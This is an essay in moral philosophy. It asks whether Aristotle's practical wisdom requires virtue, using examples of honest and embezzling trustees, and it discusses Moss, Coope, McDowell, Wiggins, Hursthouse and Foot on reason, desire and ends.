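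The honest trustee might start from the view that the best life includes dealing justly with people who depend on her. She notices that a client hasn't understood a fee, and concludes that she should explain it to him. The thief starts from the view that the best life is one of leisure. He notices that the client hasn't understood the fee, and concludes that he can safely double it. Neither draws a bad inference. Aristotle remarks that, for the sake of argument, we may put any end we like into the first premise.

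But he says that the true starting point "is not evident except to the good person", because wickedness distorts us and deceives us about the starting points of action. The argument is short enough to set out in full:

1. A practically wise person reasons from a true view of what is best.
2. What is best is evident only to a good person.
3. So a practically wise person is good.

The first premise is hard to deny, given what Aristotle means by practical wisdom. Nobody could excel at deliberating about how to live while being wrong about what to live for. A Humean will object to the second premise, and Aristotle supports it here only with the remark about wickedness.

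Earlier in the same book, Aristotle says that pleasure and pain can ruin our judgment about what to do, but leave us able to see that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles. This explains how a wicked person can be an excellent mathematician or accountant. *Courage and Temperance* (Pearson 2014) quotes the passage in which Aristotle says that vice tends to destroy the starting point, so that someone ruined by pleasure or pain no longer sees what he should be choosing everything for. This is also fairly good psychology. For example, a trustee who has grown used to expensive holidays may well come to think that his clients have more money than they need.

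The remark about the distorting effect of wickedness assumes, however, that there is a truth about what is best. A Humean can agree that bad habits change what people want, and so what they find attractive, but deny that there is anything here for them to be wrong about. Aristotle does not reply to this in VI.12. He thinks he has already shown, in the first book of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, that human beings have a characteristic function and that a good life consists in performing it well. His case that the thief is mistaken about his end can't be stronger than his case for these earlier claims.

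It is also unclear in what sense the thief fails to see the right end. He knows what honest people live for, and could probably describe it well enough to pass for one of them. Aristotle must mean that honest dealing doesn't appear to the thief as the best thing, around which he should organise his own life. This is more believable, but it makes the premise less informative, because if honest dealing did appear to him that way, he would presumably care about it and we would no longer think him wicked.

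Finally, Aristotle's reason is too weak to support his premise that only good people can see the end properly. If wickedness distorts our view of the end, then wicked people can't see it properly, but this doesn't rule out people who are neither wicked nor good, as most people are.

### Virtue needs wisdom too

In VI.13 Aristotle argues for the converse, that full virtue requires practical wisdom. He observes that people seem, in a way, to be just, brave or moderate by nature from birth. Children and wild animals have such tendencies too. But without understanding, these *natural virtues* do harm. He compares them to a strong body that moves without sight and may stumble badly. A trustee's natural generosity would be real, but if she lacked understanding, she would do more damage the stronger it was. She might lend to every client who told her a sad story, until nothing was left for those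 who had kept quiet.

Aristotle says that when such a person gains understanding, her state remains similar but becomes virtue in the strict sense. He compares this with the relation between cleverness and practical wisdom. Someone who is good-natured but not wise, or clever but not good, has something that resembles an excellence but falls short of it.

This lets him partly agree with Socrates, who thought that the virtues were all forms of knowledge. He thinks Socrates was wrong to identify the virtues with practical wisdom, but right that there is no virtue without it. Aristotle also corrects a definition that he says everyone in his day accepted, on which virtue is a state in accordance with right reason. He says that virtue is a state that involves the *presence* of right reason, which in such matters is practical wisdom. The correction is relevant to the puzzle about advice, because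 a trustee who always does what her wise friend recommends acts in accordance with right reason, but the reason is her friend's. So she doesn't yet have the virtue, however well she treats her clients.

Practical wisdom and virtue can develop together, as a child's vocabulary and grammar do, so people can acquire both even though neither can be complete without the other. Aristotle says that virtue of character comes from habit, whereas intellectual virtue comes mostly from teaching and so takes experience and time. *Aristotle's Ethics*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that he rejects Plato's view that complete virtue requires training in the sciences, mathematics and philosophy. On his view, people instead need a good upbringing, so that they learn to see on each occasion what they have most reason to do.

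Jimenez (2019), in *Empeiria and Good Habits in Aristotle's Ethics*, argues that habit and experience contribute differently to practical wisdom. Good habits give learners a grasp of the ends worth pursuing. Experience lets them recognise those ends in a particular situation and find a way to achieve them. She draws partly on Aristotle's comparison of professional soldiers, who have experience of war but lack good habits, with citizen soldiers, who have good habits but lack experience. Aristotle says that when a battle turns against them, the professionals are the first to run, while the citizens stay at their posts and die. A well-meaning trustee in her first year resembles the citizens. She wants to protect a recently widowed client, but may not have learned that his quick agreement to everything is a sign that he isn't listening. Her values are good, but she isn't practically wise yet.

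### The unity of the virtues

Aristotle also concludes that anyone who has one virtue in the full sense has them all, a thesis philosophers call the *unity of the virtues*. He accepts that the natural virtues can occur separately, because nature doesn't fit the same person equally well for all of them. But he denies this of the virtues that make someone good without qualification, since practical wisdom is a single thing, and where it is present all the virtues are present with it. He seems to reason that full bravery requires practical wisdom, and that practical wisdom requires seeing correctly what is worth pursuing and avoiding in every part of life, which takes all the virtues. On this reasoning, anyone who is fully brave is also just, generous and moderate.

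Some of this is convincing. Honesty needs courage, for example. If a trustee discovers that her senior partner has been taking money and keeps quiet because she is afraid of him, her honesty was less reliable than it seemed. Generosity similarly needs tact, because a clumsy offer of a loan may offend a proud relative.

It is harder to believe that someone who eats too much can't be fully honest. Another familiar objection is that Aristotle's own list of virtues includes magnificence, the virtue of spending large sums well, which a generous person who has never been rich has had no opportunity to acquire. A safer claim is that no virtue is reliable in someone who seriously lacks the virtues closest to it. The embezzler would still fail this test. He may be devoted to his sister, but devotion that leaves him indifferent to what he does to everyone else is at best a natural virtue.

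### Five kinds of agent

In Book 6, chapter 12, Aristotle contrasts good people with wicked ones, and in Book 7 he discusses people who fall between them. The table below combines what he says in the two books.

| | Aim | Deliberation | Feelings | Practical wisdom? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtuous person | What is fine | Good, and the person acts on it | Agree with the decision | Yes |
| Self-controlled person | The right end | Good, and the person acts on it | Strong contrary appetites, which lose | No, on the usual reading |
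| Incontinent person | The right end | May be good, but the person doesn't act on it | Contrary appetites, which win, and then regret | No |
| Vicious person | A bad end that seems good | May be good or poor | Agree with the decision, without regret | No |
| Clever villain | A bad end that seems good | Effective | As for the vicious person | No, only cleverness |

The clever villain is a vicious person who is also competent, and has a separate row because many vicious people are not competent. The entry for the vicious person's feelings follows Book 7, though elsewhere Aristotle describes wicked people as in conflict with themselves. In Book 7 he compares the incontinent person to a city that has good laws but doesn't use them, and the wicked person to a city that has bad laws and uses them. He adds that incontinent people may well be clever, which is why others sometimes mistake them for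 wise people.

### Why self-control is not enough

The self-controlled person is the hardest case for Aristotle. A third trustee might long for her clients' money every time she opens the accounts, but know that she should leave it alone and always do so. Her clients are as safe with her as with the honest trustee. Aristotle must still hold that she lacks practical wisdom, because she lacks full virtue, so he has to explain what she fails to understand.

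On the usual view, which Müller sets out in *Neither Virtue nor Vice*, there is nothing that the third trustee fails to understand. Self-controlled and incontinent people have the right values as far as their reason is concerned, and decide with a view to what is fine. They differ from virtuous people only in their non-rational desires. Aristotle certainly says something like this about incontinent people when he writes that the starting point of action survives in them. If it survives even in someone who gives in to temptation, it presumably survives in someone who resists. So wickedness has not distorted the third trustee's view of the end, and the argument of VI.12 gives us no reason to deny her practical wisdom. But if the virtues are unified, so that practical wisdom brings all of them with it, she can't have it, because she lacks moderation.

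Aristotle's explanation of why the incontinent lack wisdom doesn't help here either. He says in Book 7 that a wise person knows what to do and does it, but the third trustee does this too. Müller thinks the usual view faces a problem. It would be easier to explain why self-controlled people aren't wise if their values did differ from those of the virtuous.

Coope (2012) takes up this question in *Why does Aristotle Think that Ethical Virtue is Required for Practical Wisdom?* Since practical wisdom is an excellence of the rational part of the soul, an answer must show that being prone to bad appetites implies some failing in that part. Pointing out that the self-controlled person has bad appetites is not enough, because appetites belong to the non-rational part. John McDowell, a contemporary Aristotelian, would avoid this task by drawing the line between the parts less sharply. In a passage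 that Jimenez quotes, he says that practical wisdom is not separable from the product of training the desires, in which case badly trained desires are already a defect in wisdom. Coope rejects this because she wants to give due weight to what Aristotle says about the parts of the soul.

She proposes that the self-controlled person fails to take a specifically rational kind of pleasure in fine action. The honest trustee enjoys dealing fairly with her clients because she appreciates what is fine about it, and this enjoyment belongs to her reason and not to her appetites. The third trustee judges correctly that she should deal fairly, but doesn't enjoy doing so in this way. The proposal is at least partly right, since we would hesitate to say that someone fully understood a piece of music if she could analyse it correctly but never enjoyed it.

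Coope points out a remaining problem. Someone might take the right kind of pleasure in fine action and still have bad appetites, like a trustee who delights in treating her clients well but also has to fight a craving for drink. Such a person would apparently be practically wise without being virtuous, which Aristotle says is impossible. Coope ends with some suggestions about how Aristotle might respond. One possible response is that fully enjoying fine action leaves no room for such cravings. But that is a claim about human psychology, and it isn't obviously true. It would also make the link between wisdom and virtue depend on how human appetites happen to work.

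Other scholars deny that Aristotle meant to exclude the self-controlled person from practical wisdom. He praises self-control repeatedly, and a difficult passage of his *Eudemian Ethics* seems to describe it as practical wisdom making good use of unruly desires. On this interpretation, practical wisdom requires a love of what is fine, but not perfect appetites. This has the advantage that a trustee can be wise without being perfectly virtuous, but it requires a loose reading of Aristotle's claim that wisdom brings *all* the virtues with it. It still excludes the embezzler, who has no love of what is fine.

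### What sets the ends

Aristotle claims that virtue makes the goal right, while practical wisdom makes us do what leads to it. This can sound like Hume's view, because if virtue is a trained condition of our feelings and desires, then desire sets the ends and reason only finds the means.

Jessica Moss accepts much of this. In *Virtue Makes the Goal Right* (2011) and a later book, she argues that the habituated, non-rational part of the soul supplies our ends and that reason works out how to achieve them. Hämäläinen, in *Aristotle on the Cognition of Value*, traces this kind of interpretation to the nineteenth-century scholars Julius Walter and Eduard Zeller, and knows of no recent defender before Moss. Aristotle's text supports it well. In Book 2 he says that having the virtues depends on choosing the acts for themselves and from a steady disposition, which we come to do by acting justly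 many times, and that knowledge counts for little or nothing. In Book 3 he says that we deliberate about what leads to our ends and not about the ends themselves. A doctor, for example, doesn't deliberate about whether to heal, or an orator about whether to persuade.

Moss also explains how something non-rational could present us with an end. On her account, as Hämäläinen reports it, imagination (*phantasia*) pictures ends as pleasant based on pleasures we have had. A child whose parents make her share her toys may discover that she likes sharing, and from then on the thought of sharing attracts her. A good upbringing would consist of many such discoveries. Reason may do no more with her ends than label the attractive pictures "good" so that she can use them in deliberation.

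If Moss is right, Aristotle and Hume agree that reason doesn't supply our ends, but they still disagree about whether ends can be correct. Hume thinks a passion can't be true or false because it doesn't represent anything. For Aristotle, the attractive picture represents something as good, and that can be false. The embezzler's habits have left him with a false picture of the best life, so he is badly wrong about what to pursue even though his calculations contain no error. On Moss's interpretation, then, he makes a mistake of reason in the sense that he reasons from a false premise and therefore isn't wise, but the falsehood comes from his character.

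Hämäläinen defends the older, *rationalist* interpretation, which goes back at least to Aspasius, a second-century AD commentator on the *Nicomachean Ethics*. On this interpretation, we need reason to recognise which ends are good. Aristotle says in Book 1 that reason urges people towards what is best, and that the desiring part of the soul should obey it. Hämäläinen adds that not everything we find attractive is good, so we need a way to tell good ends from merely pleasant ones. The best end, a life of acting well, is also very abstract, and pursuing it may not feel pleasant at the time. He also thinks that Moss's interpretation makes Aristotle's views about moral responsibility incoherent.

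A defender of Moss can answer the point about pleasure by saying that people with a good upbringing find good ends pleasant, so they don't need reason to tell which ends are good. This works for people lucky enough to have been raised well, but it leaves everyone else with no obvious way to discover that their ends are bad, which would raise a problem about responsibility.

The textual evidence gives some support to both sides. In VI.9 Aristotle calls practical wisdom the "true conception" of something, and the Greek can mean either the end or what leads to the end. The first reading would support the rationalists, but Hämäläinen himself favors the second, because VI.12 and VI.13 assign the end to virtue. The claim that full virtue needs practical wisdom is better evidence for the rationalists. If full virtue sets the right end, and nobody has it without wisdom, then reason seems to have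 some part in setting the end. But Moss's side can reply that virtue might need wisdom only to achieve that end, as a strong body needs sight to avoid falling.

Other views fall between these two positions. Jimenez divides the work much as Moss does, but she counts specifying what the end requires in the circumstances as part of "what leads to the end". She takes no position on whether what we learn from habit is rational. Müller, in *Aristotle on Virtue of Character and the Authority of Reason*, places virtue of character in the non-rational part of the soul, as Moss does, but thinks it amounts to a love of practical wisdom, which gives reason direct authority over our desires. David Wiggins argues that working out what an end consists in is a kind of deliberation.

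On the rationalist interpretation, Aristotle and Hume disagree directly. Recognising good ends is a task of reason, so the embezzler's reason has failed even though his plans are excellent. But Aristotle would then need to explain how reason recognises a good end, whereas Moss can explain how people come to have good ends by pointing to upbringing and remembered pleasure.

### Reason in the action itself

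According to Piñeros Glasscock, both sides have taken the sentence about virtue and the goal out of context. It belongs to Aristotle's discussion of a puzzle about what practical wisdom is for. If wisdom only found the means, we could get its benefits by asking an adviser, and Aristotle would have left the puzzle unsolved.

He also argues that Aristotle doesn't say in this sentence that virtue *alone* makes the goal right. Someone who writes that the amygdala regulates fear and the hypothalamus regulates hunger isn't denying that the two depend on each other. A few lines later, Aristotle says in the same style that virtue makes the decision right, but at the end of VI.13 he says that a right decision also requires practical wisdom. If the remark about decisions is compatible with a role for wisdom, the remark about the goal may be too. This argument is strong because it relies only on how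 Aristotle himself writes in these two chapters.

Piñeros Glasscock thinks that Aristotle solves the puzzle by giving practical wisdom a second role, that of carrying out decisions. In his example, a woman decides to offer money to her brother, who has been out of work for months and is too proud to ask. Her decision leaves open whether to come straight to the point, which words to avoid, and whether to take him to lunch first. She has to settle these as she goes, by watching how he reacts. Someone who had merely been told to offer help might do it so badly that the brother refused.

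This can't be the whole solution, because a surgeon also needs skill to carry out a decision to operate, and because a clumsy person might succeed by luck. So Piñeros Glasscock adds a requirement about understanding. A patient who takes a pill because her doctor says it will cure her recovers, and so does a doctor with the same illness who takes it knowing why it works. In medicine only recovery matters. Acting generously is different, because no one can do it without understanding it. A woman who helped her brother only to avoid public censure would attend throughout to how the help looked, while a generous sister would attend to his need. On this view, only a virtuous person grasps what is fine about helping, so only she can let it guide her actions.

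This gives Aristotle a better answer to whether the two trustees have the same skill. For years before the theft, the embezzler looked after his clients as carefully as the honest trustee looked after hers. Piñeros Glasscock would say that their actions were only superficially the same, like the sounds made by the Spanish speaker and her imitator. But he also treats cleverness as a general ability to act under the guidance of one's aims, whatever they are, and the embezzler has that ability. The embezzler lacks a grasp of what is fine, and the evidence for this is again Aristotle's remark that wickedness distorts our view of the starting point.

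Piñeros Glasscock concludes that asking whether Aristotle was a Humean is a mistake. Hume and his opponents both assume that reason operates inside the mind and affects what we do only indirectly, through beliefs and desires. They disagree about whether reason can produce the desires. Aristotle instead divides the world into living and non-living things, and counts action among the activities of living things. For Aristotle, a clockmaker who skilfully repairs a watch exercises reason in the repair itself, just as a mathematician does in a proof.

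If this is right, Hume's question of how reason could move us seems less pressing, because we already exercise reason in acting. But the question about ends may remain. Piñeros Glasscock answers it by holding that virtue and reason together set a good person's aims. A Humean could agree that the embezzler exercises reason as he types out a false invoice, and still ask what makes his end a mistake.

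## Modern Aristotelian accounts: deliberating about ends and seeing what matters

Since the 1970s, several philosophers have argued for something like Aristotle's conclusion without relying on his view of the soul. David Wiggins argued that working out what our ends amount to is a task for practical intelligence. John McDowell argued that a kind person knows something about how to act that nobody could write down as rules. Philippa Foot and Michael Thompson argued that we should judge human reasoning as we judge the roots of an oak, by what living things of that kind need. On each of these views, the embezzler could plan brilliantly and still lack part of practical intelligence.

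### Working out what an end amounts to

Aristotle says that we deliberate about what leads to our ends. Wiggins (1980), in *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, points out that this can mean two things. Something can lead to an end by causing it, as a drug causes relief from pain. It can also be a *constituent* of the end, which means that having it counts as achieving the end, wholly or in part. A long dinner with old friends, for example, may be part of a good holiday.

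Many important ends are too vague for us to start by looking for ways to bring them about. Suppose a mother wants to be a good parent to her fourteen-year-old son. He is a talented swimmer, but he has begun skipping training and spending his evenings in his room. Her firm has just offered her a better job that would keep her away from home three nights a week. She knows how to get him to the pool by six and roughly what the extra salary would pay for, but she doesn't know what being a good parent to him requires this year.

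At first she thinks being a good parent means not letting him waste his talent. But when she pictures the next few months of arguments in the car, she realises that the medals would matter more to her than to him. Perhaps it means being someone he can talk to when something is wrong. This seems closer to what she wanted all along, though she couldn't have said so before. He only ever talks late in the evening, so she would have to turn down the job. If she couldn't afford to, she would have to think again about what else might count as being a good parent to him. Philosophers call this kind of deliberation *specification*.

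According to Wiggins, Aristotle was convinced that finding and specifying the end is partly an intellectual problem and belongs to practical wisdom. If so, the Humean division of labour between desire and reason looks too simple. Desire gave the mother the aim of being a good parent, but she worked out most of what that involved by thinking about it.

A Humean can accept nearly all of this. Williams's account of deliberation includes working out what would make an evening entertaining, and *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* lists him among those who think that all genuinely practical reasoning is about ends. But the Humean will add that the mother didn't choose between her two ideas by thinking alone. She preferred the second because she wants her son to be happy more than she wants medals, so a further desire guided the specification.

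The mother wasn't aware of this further desire beforehand, so the Humean needs to explain what it was. Fehige's *Instrumentalism* (2001) offers an account of desire that would help. Roughly, something is dear to a person if picturing it fully and vividly would please her. A father repairing a tap isn't thinking about his children, but they are still dear to him. Fehige suggests refinements, such as asking how the person would feel when sober, awake and undisturbed by other thoughts. On this account, the mother was finding out what she already wanted. The account also avoids a regress. "I want him to be happy" is vague too, so it seems to need another desire to specify it. But she may be disposed to feel pleased at one picture of his happiness and not at another, even if she can't put the difference into words.

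Millgram's dissertation, *Instrumental and Non-Instrumental Practical Reasoning* (1991), defends three kinds of reasoning about ends that go beyond finding means, and they are a good test of the Humean reply. In one kind, we learn more about the things we want and discover that they are incompatible. The mother may want her son to become independent and also to go on telling her everything. Once she understands what independence involves at his age, she has to revise one of these wishes. In a review of Millgram's later book, Andrei Buckareff describes a kind of instrumentalist who holds that practical reasoning starts from desires that cannot be revised. The mother's case is a problem for that view, but not for modern Humeans who want an agent's ends to cohere, since they can say that the weaker wish should give way.

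Pleasure is a harder test. Millgram argues that we can find out what is desirable in itself by attending to what we enjoy. The mother may discover that swimming competitions bore her and that she loves the drive home. Fehige's account suggests that she has discovered a desire, whereas Millgram thinks she has evidence about what is worth wanting. The difference matters if her pleasure can mislead her. Suppose she enjoys the drives because her son is lonely at school and has nobody else to talk to, and she decides that this isn't the closeness she should aim for. Millgram can say that she has corrected a mistake. A Humean has to say that another desire, for her son to have friends, was stronger. That is plausible in this case, but a Humean who supposes a new desire whenever the mother changes her mind makes the theory untestable. The Humean should have independent evidence of the desire, such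 as how she would have felt a year ago if someone had described her son's loneliness to her.

Millgram's third kind of reasoning involves love or friendship, which he thinks helps us adjust our ends rationally. If the son gives up swimming and starts collecting beetles, his mother may come to care about beetles too, and not merely as a way of pleasing him. A Humean can say that her new interest grew out of her love, which is itself a desire or a group of desires. But because the interest isn't a means to anything she already wanted, the Humean must either treat it as something that merely happened to her or accept that reasoning can lead from old final ends to new ones.

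Humeans can therefore keep their reply, but only if they give up the narrow claim that reason does nothing except find means. They can still deny that any standard outside the agent's own desires makes a specification correct. Suppose a father fully and calmly pictures his son as obedient and rather frightened, and is delighted. Wiggins reads Aristotle as holding that we wish for something because we think it good, rather than the other way round. On that view the father is mistaken about what being a good parent is. This seems right as long as he is trying to be a good parent. If he says that he only wants an obedient son and doesn't care what anyone calls it, Wiggins's point about specification no longer shows that he is mistaken.

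The embezzler's end, a life of leisure, is as vague as the mother's end of being a good parent, and he may have worked out with real insight that he would be happier with a garden than a yacht. In his dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, Henry Richardson asks how we can avoid specifying an end arbitrarily when our other ends are also relevant and may conflict. Considering her other ends helps the mother, who cares about many things besides swimming, but the embezzler's other ends give him no reason to prefer leisure he has paid for honestly.

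Specification is not unique to ethics either. Birondo, in *Aristotle and Expertise*, observes that doctors need it too, even though their end is always health. When a competent patient whose suffering is incurable asks to come off life support, her doctor has to decide whether agreeing is what pursuing health means in her case. The embezzler had to decide every week what financial security meant for an eighty-year-old widow or a man with a disabled son, and he decided well. Wiggins is right that practical intelligence includes judgment about what ends amount to, but a bad person can have a good deal of that judgment.

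### Kindness without a rule book

Intelligence and goodness would be more closely connected if some of what good people know were available only to them. McDowell comes close to saying this in *Virtue and Reason* (1979). He describes kindness as a reliable sensitivity to a certain kind of requirement that situations impose on us, and compares it to perception. A kind trustee notices that a client is ashamed of having spent too much, and for her this is reason enough to raise the subject gently, without a further incentive such as a good reputation.

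Kindness can't simply be a tendency to spare people's feelings, because sometimes the important fact is that somebody else has a right. A trustee shouldn't give one brother the other's share of their mother's savings, even if refusing upsets him. McDowell says that a kind person has to be able to recognise such cases, and therefore that nobody can be fully kind without being fair. He generalises this to all the virtues and concludes that they are a single sensitivity. This is a clearer argument for the unity of the virtues than Aristotle's, but it assumes that a genuine virtue never leads to wrong conduct, whereas we ordinarily call people kind even if their kindness sometimes makes them unfair.

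McDowell thinks no set of rules could capture what a kind person knows. However carefully we drew up the rules, applying them mechanically would strike us as wrong in some cases. Suppose the trustee's rule is to tell clients about serious losses at once. Then a client telephones from hospital the night before an operation, and telling him seems cruel. She adds an exception for people who are ill, but the next ill client has to decide by morning whether to sell his house. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* suggests that we might call Aristotle the "forefather" of particularism, the view that moral judgment doesn't depend on general principles, partly because he thought moral generalisations hold only for the most part.

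McDowell uses an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein to argue that a kind person can be consistent without applying a rule. A pupil learns to add 2 each time and writes the series correctly up to 1000. Then he writes 1004 and 1008, and we can't persuade him that he has made a mistake. Everything he had said and done before was compatible with his going on like this. So even in arithmetic, grasping a rule isn't like having a mechanism in the mind that guarantees the next step. We expect each other to go on in the same way, and we usually do, because we share a sense of what is similar to what. McDowell takes this idea from Stanley Cavell, who includes in this shared sense our "routes of interest and feeling". If even arithmetic depends on it, relying on it in ethics doesn't make moral judgment arbitrary. McDowell admits that ethics, unlike mathematics, has hard cases on which people permanently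 disagree, but he thinks mathematics still depends on the shared sense.

This fits the way people learn to be kind. Adults show a child what to do in a few cases and talk about why, and the child can then handle new ones. It would be more surprising if, from so little teaching, she had worked out a formula that none of her teachers could state.

McDowell also explains what takes the place of rules. In his example, someone misses a pleasant party to comfort a friend who is in trouble. Her concern for her friends and her awareness that this one needs her partly explain her choice, but she also has other concerns and knows other facts that might have moved her. No fixed ranking of concerns would explain the choice, because no ranking suits every situation. McDowell, borrowing a term from Wiggins, says that her friend's trouble is the *salient* fact for her. He means that she not only notices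 the trouble but sees it as a reason to act, and one that silences competing reasons instead of outweighing them.

### What an outsider could learn

Someone who didn't share a kind person's concerns might seem unable to apply the word "kind" to new cases, because he would have neither a rule to follow nor a sense of which cases were alike. McDowell doesn't say this outright in *Virtue and Reason*, but in the later *Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following* (1981) he doubts that an outsider could master such a word without at least trying to understand the concern behind it.

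Confidence tricksters are an obvious problem for the stronger claim. A man who befriends lonely people for their money has to know which remarks will comfort them and which offers of help will seem pushy. He meets new people every week, and he would not make a living if he often misjudged them.

Perhaps he does this by simulation, imagining what he would do if he cared. McDowell leaves room for this when he allows, in a note, that we can appreciate a way of thinking from outside if it is close enough to our own. A trickster who loves his sister can ask himself what he would say to a victim if she were his sister. He then understands kindness partly because he has a good value of his own. Someone who cared for nobody would have much less to base the simulation on.

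But someone with no interest in being kind might also learn from examples. Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000), in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, describe how purely descriptive information changes our moral judgments. We judge that someone was wrong to break a promise, then that it was right when we learn that breaking it saved a life, then that it was wrong after all when we learn that many more people died as a result. They argue that such judgments must respond to some pattern in the facts, since otherwise it is hard to see what we learn when we learn moral words from a limited number of examples. If there is a pattern, he might pick it up, even if it is too complicated for anyone to state.

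They object to the view that morality is *shapeless*, meaning that the actions a moral word applies to have nothing in common at the level of natural facts. *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (2013), which defends a limited version of this view, reports their objection that words apply to things because of how those things are. A follower of McDowell can answer that kind acts do have something in common, but that only people with certain concerns would group them together. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that kind acts must share a natural feature, but it does little to show that an outsider couldn't learn to apply the word. He only needs to get good at predicting what kind people will say about these acts, which he can practise with the people he meets, even if he never discovers what the acts have in common.

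Väyrynen raises a different difficulty in *Shapelessness in Context*, arguing that general factors not specific to evaluation can explain why no non-evaluative classification seems to capture what evaluative words apply to. If so, the lack of rules for kindness doesn't show that caring about people has a special role in recognising it. Nobody can write exact rules for what counts as a chair either, but we recognise new designs as chairs without caring about chairs.

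The outsider argument is therefore weak as a claim about prediction. With enough practice, the embezzler could correctly say whether almost any act would be kind. He might make more mistakes than the honest trustee, because she is sorry whenever she finds she has hurt someone, while he has little reason to think about it unless it harms his own interests. But this is a difference of degree, and someone who swindles people for a living has many chances to practice.

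McDowell's point is more defensible as a claim about what people see as a reason. Suppose both trustees notice that the recently widowed client is confused by a new investment, and both know that it would be kind to stop and start again another day. She sees the client's confusion as a reason to stop, while the other trustee sees it as a reason to bring out the form that needs signing. Even if he can predict exactly what she will do, he doesn't share her view of the situation, because predicting that someone will treat a fact as a reason is different from treating it as one.

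A Humean will probably say that this is just a difference in desire. McDowell replies that we can't divide a kind person's view of a situation into neutral information and a separate desire. The desire would have to be for the life that she thinks people should live, and we can't say what that life is without relying on her judgments about particular cases. This only shows that we can't describe the desire independently of those judgments, and a Humean might answer that many desires are like this, such as the desire to write a good novel. McDowell also accepts that nobody can show, from a standpoint outside virtue, that virtue is rational. So even if he is right that the embezzler fails to see something, he doesn't claim to have an argument that would convince the embezzler of it.

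### How much of practical wisdom is worldly knowledge

Rosalind Hursthouse, another modern Aristotelian, gives the embezzler more credit. In *Practical Wisdom*, Hursthouse (2006) complains that most accounts of Aristotle compare the wise person with wicked or weak-willed people. She compares the wise person with people who mean well but lack experience, to find out what experience adds. She thinks much of the answer is just worldly knowledge. A wise person needs a certain amount of it, and some wicked people have that much too, though the wise person's knowledge is superior and goes beyond theirs.

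A good trustee should know things of this sort, for example that a client who keeps saying money doesn't matter is often worried about it. She should also know that many clients who are given bad news first will not hear what she says next. The embezzler can know all of this. He can also have what Aristotle in Book 6 calls comprehension, the ability to judge well what other people say about practical matters, since he can tell when a colleague is giving a client foolish advice. In some areas he probably knows more than the honest trustee, who may never have thought about how to hide a false fee and would protect her clients better if she had.

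The embezzler would find it hard to get knowledge that depends on being honest with people. Someone who wants to know whether an old friend would forgive him for something serious has to tell the friend what he did, and the embezzler can't risk that. His friends think he doesn't steal, so their affection teaches him little about how they would treat him if they knew. This may be part of what makes the wise person's version superior. The gap in the embezzler's knowledge of how to live is real, though small compared with everything he does know. It comes from his having a secret, so a man with bad values but nothing to hide might not have it.

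Birondo suggests another way the embezzler might fall short. He argues that full expertise includes commitment to its purpose. A surgeon who makes a half-hearted attempt at a routine life-saving operation, and says she could have done it if she had really wanted to, has skill only in a thin sense. He compares her to a man who says he could be faithful to his wife if he really wanted to. Birondo also tells an apparently true story about the basketball player Samuel Dalembert, who averaged 8.6 rebounds a game. Before the last game of a season, a coach told him that 18 more rebounds would earn him a $50,000 bonus, and he had them by half-time. Birondo counts Dalembert's purely financial motive against his expertise.

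One could equally conclude that Dalembert had been a superb rebounder all season and hadn't tried. Either way, he had the ability and his team couldn't rely on it. The same is true of the embezzler. There is good reason to call reliability part of a trustee's skill, since clients who look for a skilled trustee want one they can rely on. But that doesn't identify anything the honest trustee can do that the embezzler can't.

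### Foot's change of mind

Even if the two trustees have much the same skill, the embezzler might still be making a mistake in how he uses it. Philippa Foot argued in her 1972 paper *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* that he need not be. She took her terms from Kant. A hypothetical imperative, such as "take the night train", applies to you because of something you want, such as arriving by nine, while a categorical imperative applies whatever you want. Moral rules seem categorical, because we still say that the embezzler ought not to steal even after we learn that he doesn't care about his clients.

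Foot pointed out that we apply rules of etiquette, like moral rules, to people regardless of what they want. One rule says that you should answer a third-person invitation in the third person, and we don't take this back when we learn that somebody thinks etiquette is silly. Yet hardly anyone believes that such a person must have a reason to follow the rule. So the fact that we apply moral rules in the same way doesn't show that everyone has a reason to obey them. On this view, the embezzler is a villain, but he isn't irrational. People who care about justice do have reasons to be just, and Foot compared them to volunteers in an army, who may fight as loyally as conscripts.

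McDowell replied to Foot in 1978, arguing that moral reasons don't depend on what a person desires and are in a certain sense inescapable (Bakhurst, 2022, *Categorical Moral Requirements*). The following year, in *Virtue and Reason*, he added that Foot's criticisms showed that nothing outside morality could guarantee its rationality, but that she then mistakenly sought another outside guarantee by basing that rationality on desires.

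Foot explained in *Natural Goodness* (2001) why she had given up her earlier view. She had assumed that reasons for action depend on an agent's desires or interests, but she came to think this was wrong even for prudence. A young man who doesn't care what happens to him in old age still has a reason to look after his health. If his future needs can give him a reason that doesn't depend on his present desires, perhaps the clients' needs can give the embezzler one too. Hume would have rejected this argument, because he denied that preferring one's own lesser good is contrary to reason. But many people who agree with Hume about morality think imprudence is irrational, and they need to explain why the two cases differ.

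Foot also credited the philosopher Warren Quinn, who asked why practical rationality should matter so much to us if it could serve any end, however disgraceful. She concluded that she had been wrong to start with a theory of rational action and then try to fit morality into it, because the goodness of an action might be one of the conditions for its being rational.

### Oaks, wolves and promises

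To defend this idea, Foot needed a standard of goodness that didn't depend on what anyone wanted, and she found it in the way we describe living things. Michael Thompson had pointed out that statements like "the mayfly breeds shortly before dying" describe a form of life rather than an average, since most mayflies die before they can breed. Foot used such statements to evaluate individuals. An oak needs deep, strong roots because it grows tall and heavy, so an oak with shallow roots is defective even if it never faces a storm. A wolf that shares the food without joining the hunt is defective too, because wolves live by hunting together.

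Foot took from Elizabeth Anscombe the idea that human beings need to be able to bind each other with promises, since much of what they do together would be impossible if they could only use force or affection. She concluded that someone who breaks his word whenever it is safe is defective as a human being. She placed the defect in his practical reason, because human beings live by recognising reasons and acting on them, and he fails to recognise one. On her account, an embezzler's comfortable retirement would not be evidence that he reasoned well, just as the absence of storms is not evidence that an oak has good roots.

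McDowell had already described a difficulty for views of this kind in *Two Sorts of Naturalism* (1995). He imagines a wolf that acquires reason. It can now think about ways of behaving that don't come naturally to wolves, and ask why it should join the hunt. If we answer that wolves need to hunt together, it can agree, but point out that the others will hunt anyway and that it would rather sleep and eat its share afterwards. Once an animal can reason about what to do, a fact about its species is only one thing it may take into account. Similarly, the embezzler, whose fraud depends on trust, can agree that human beings need to trust each other.

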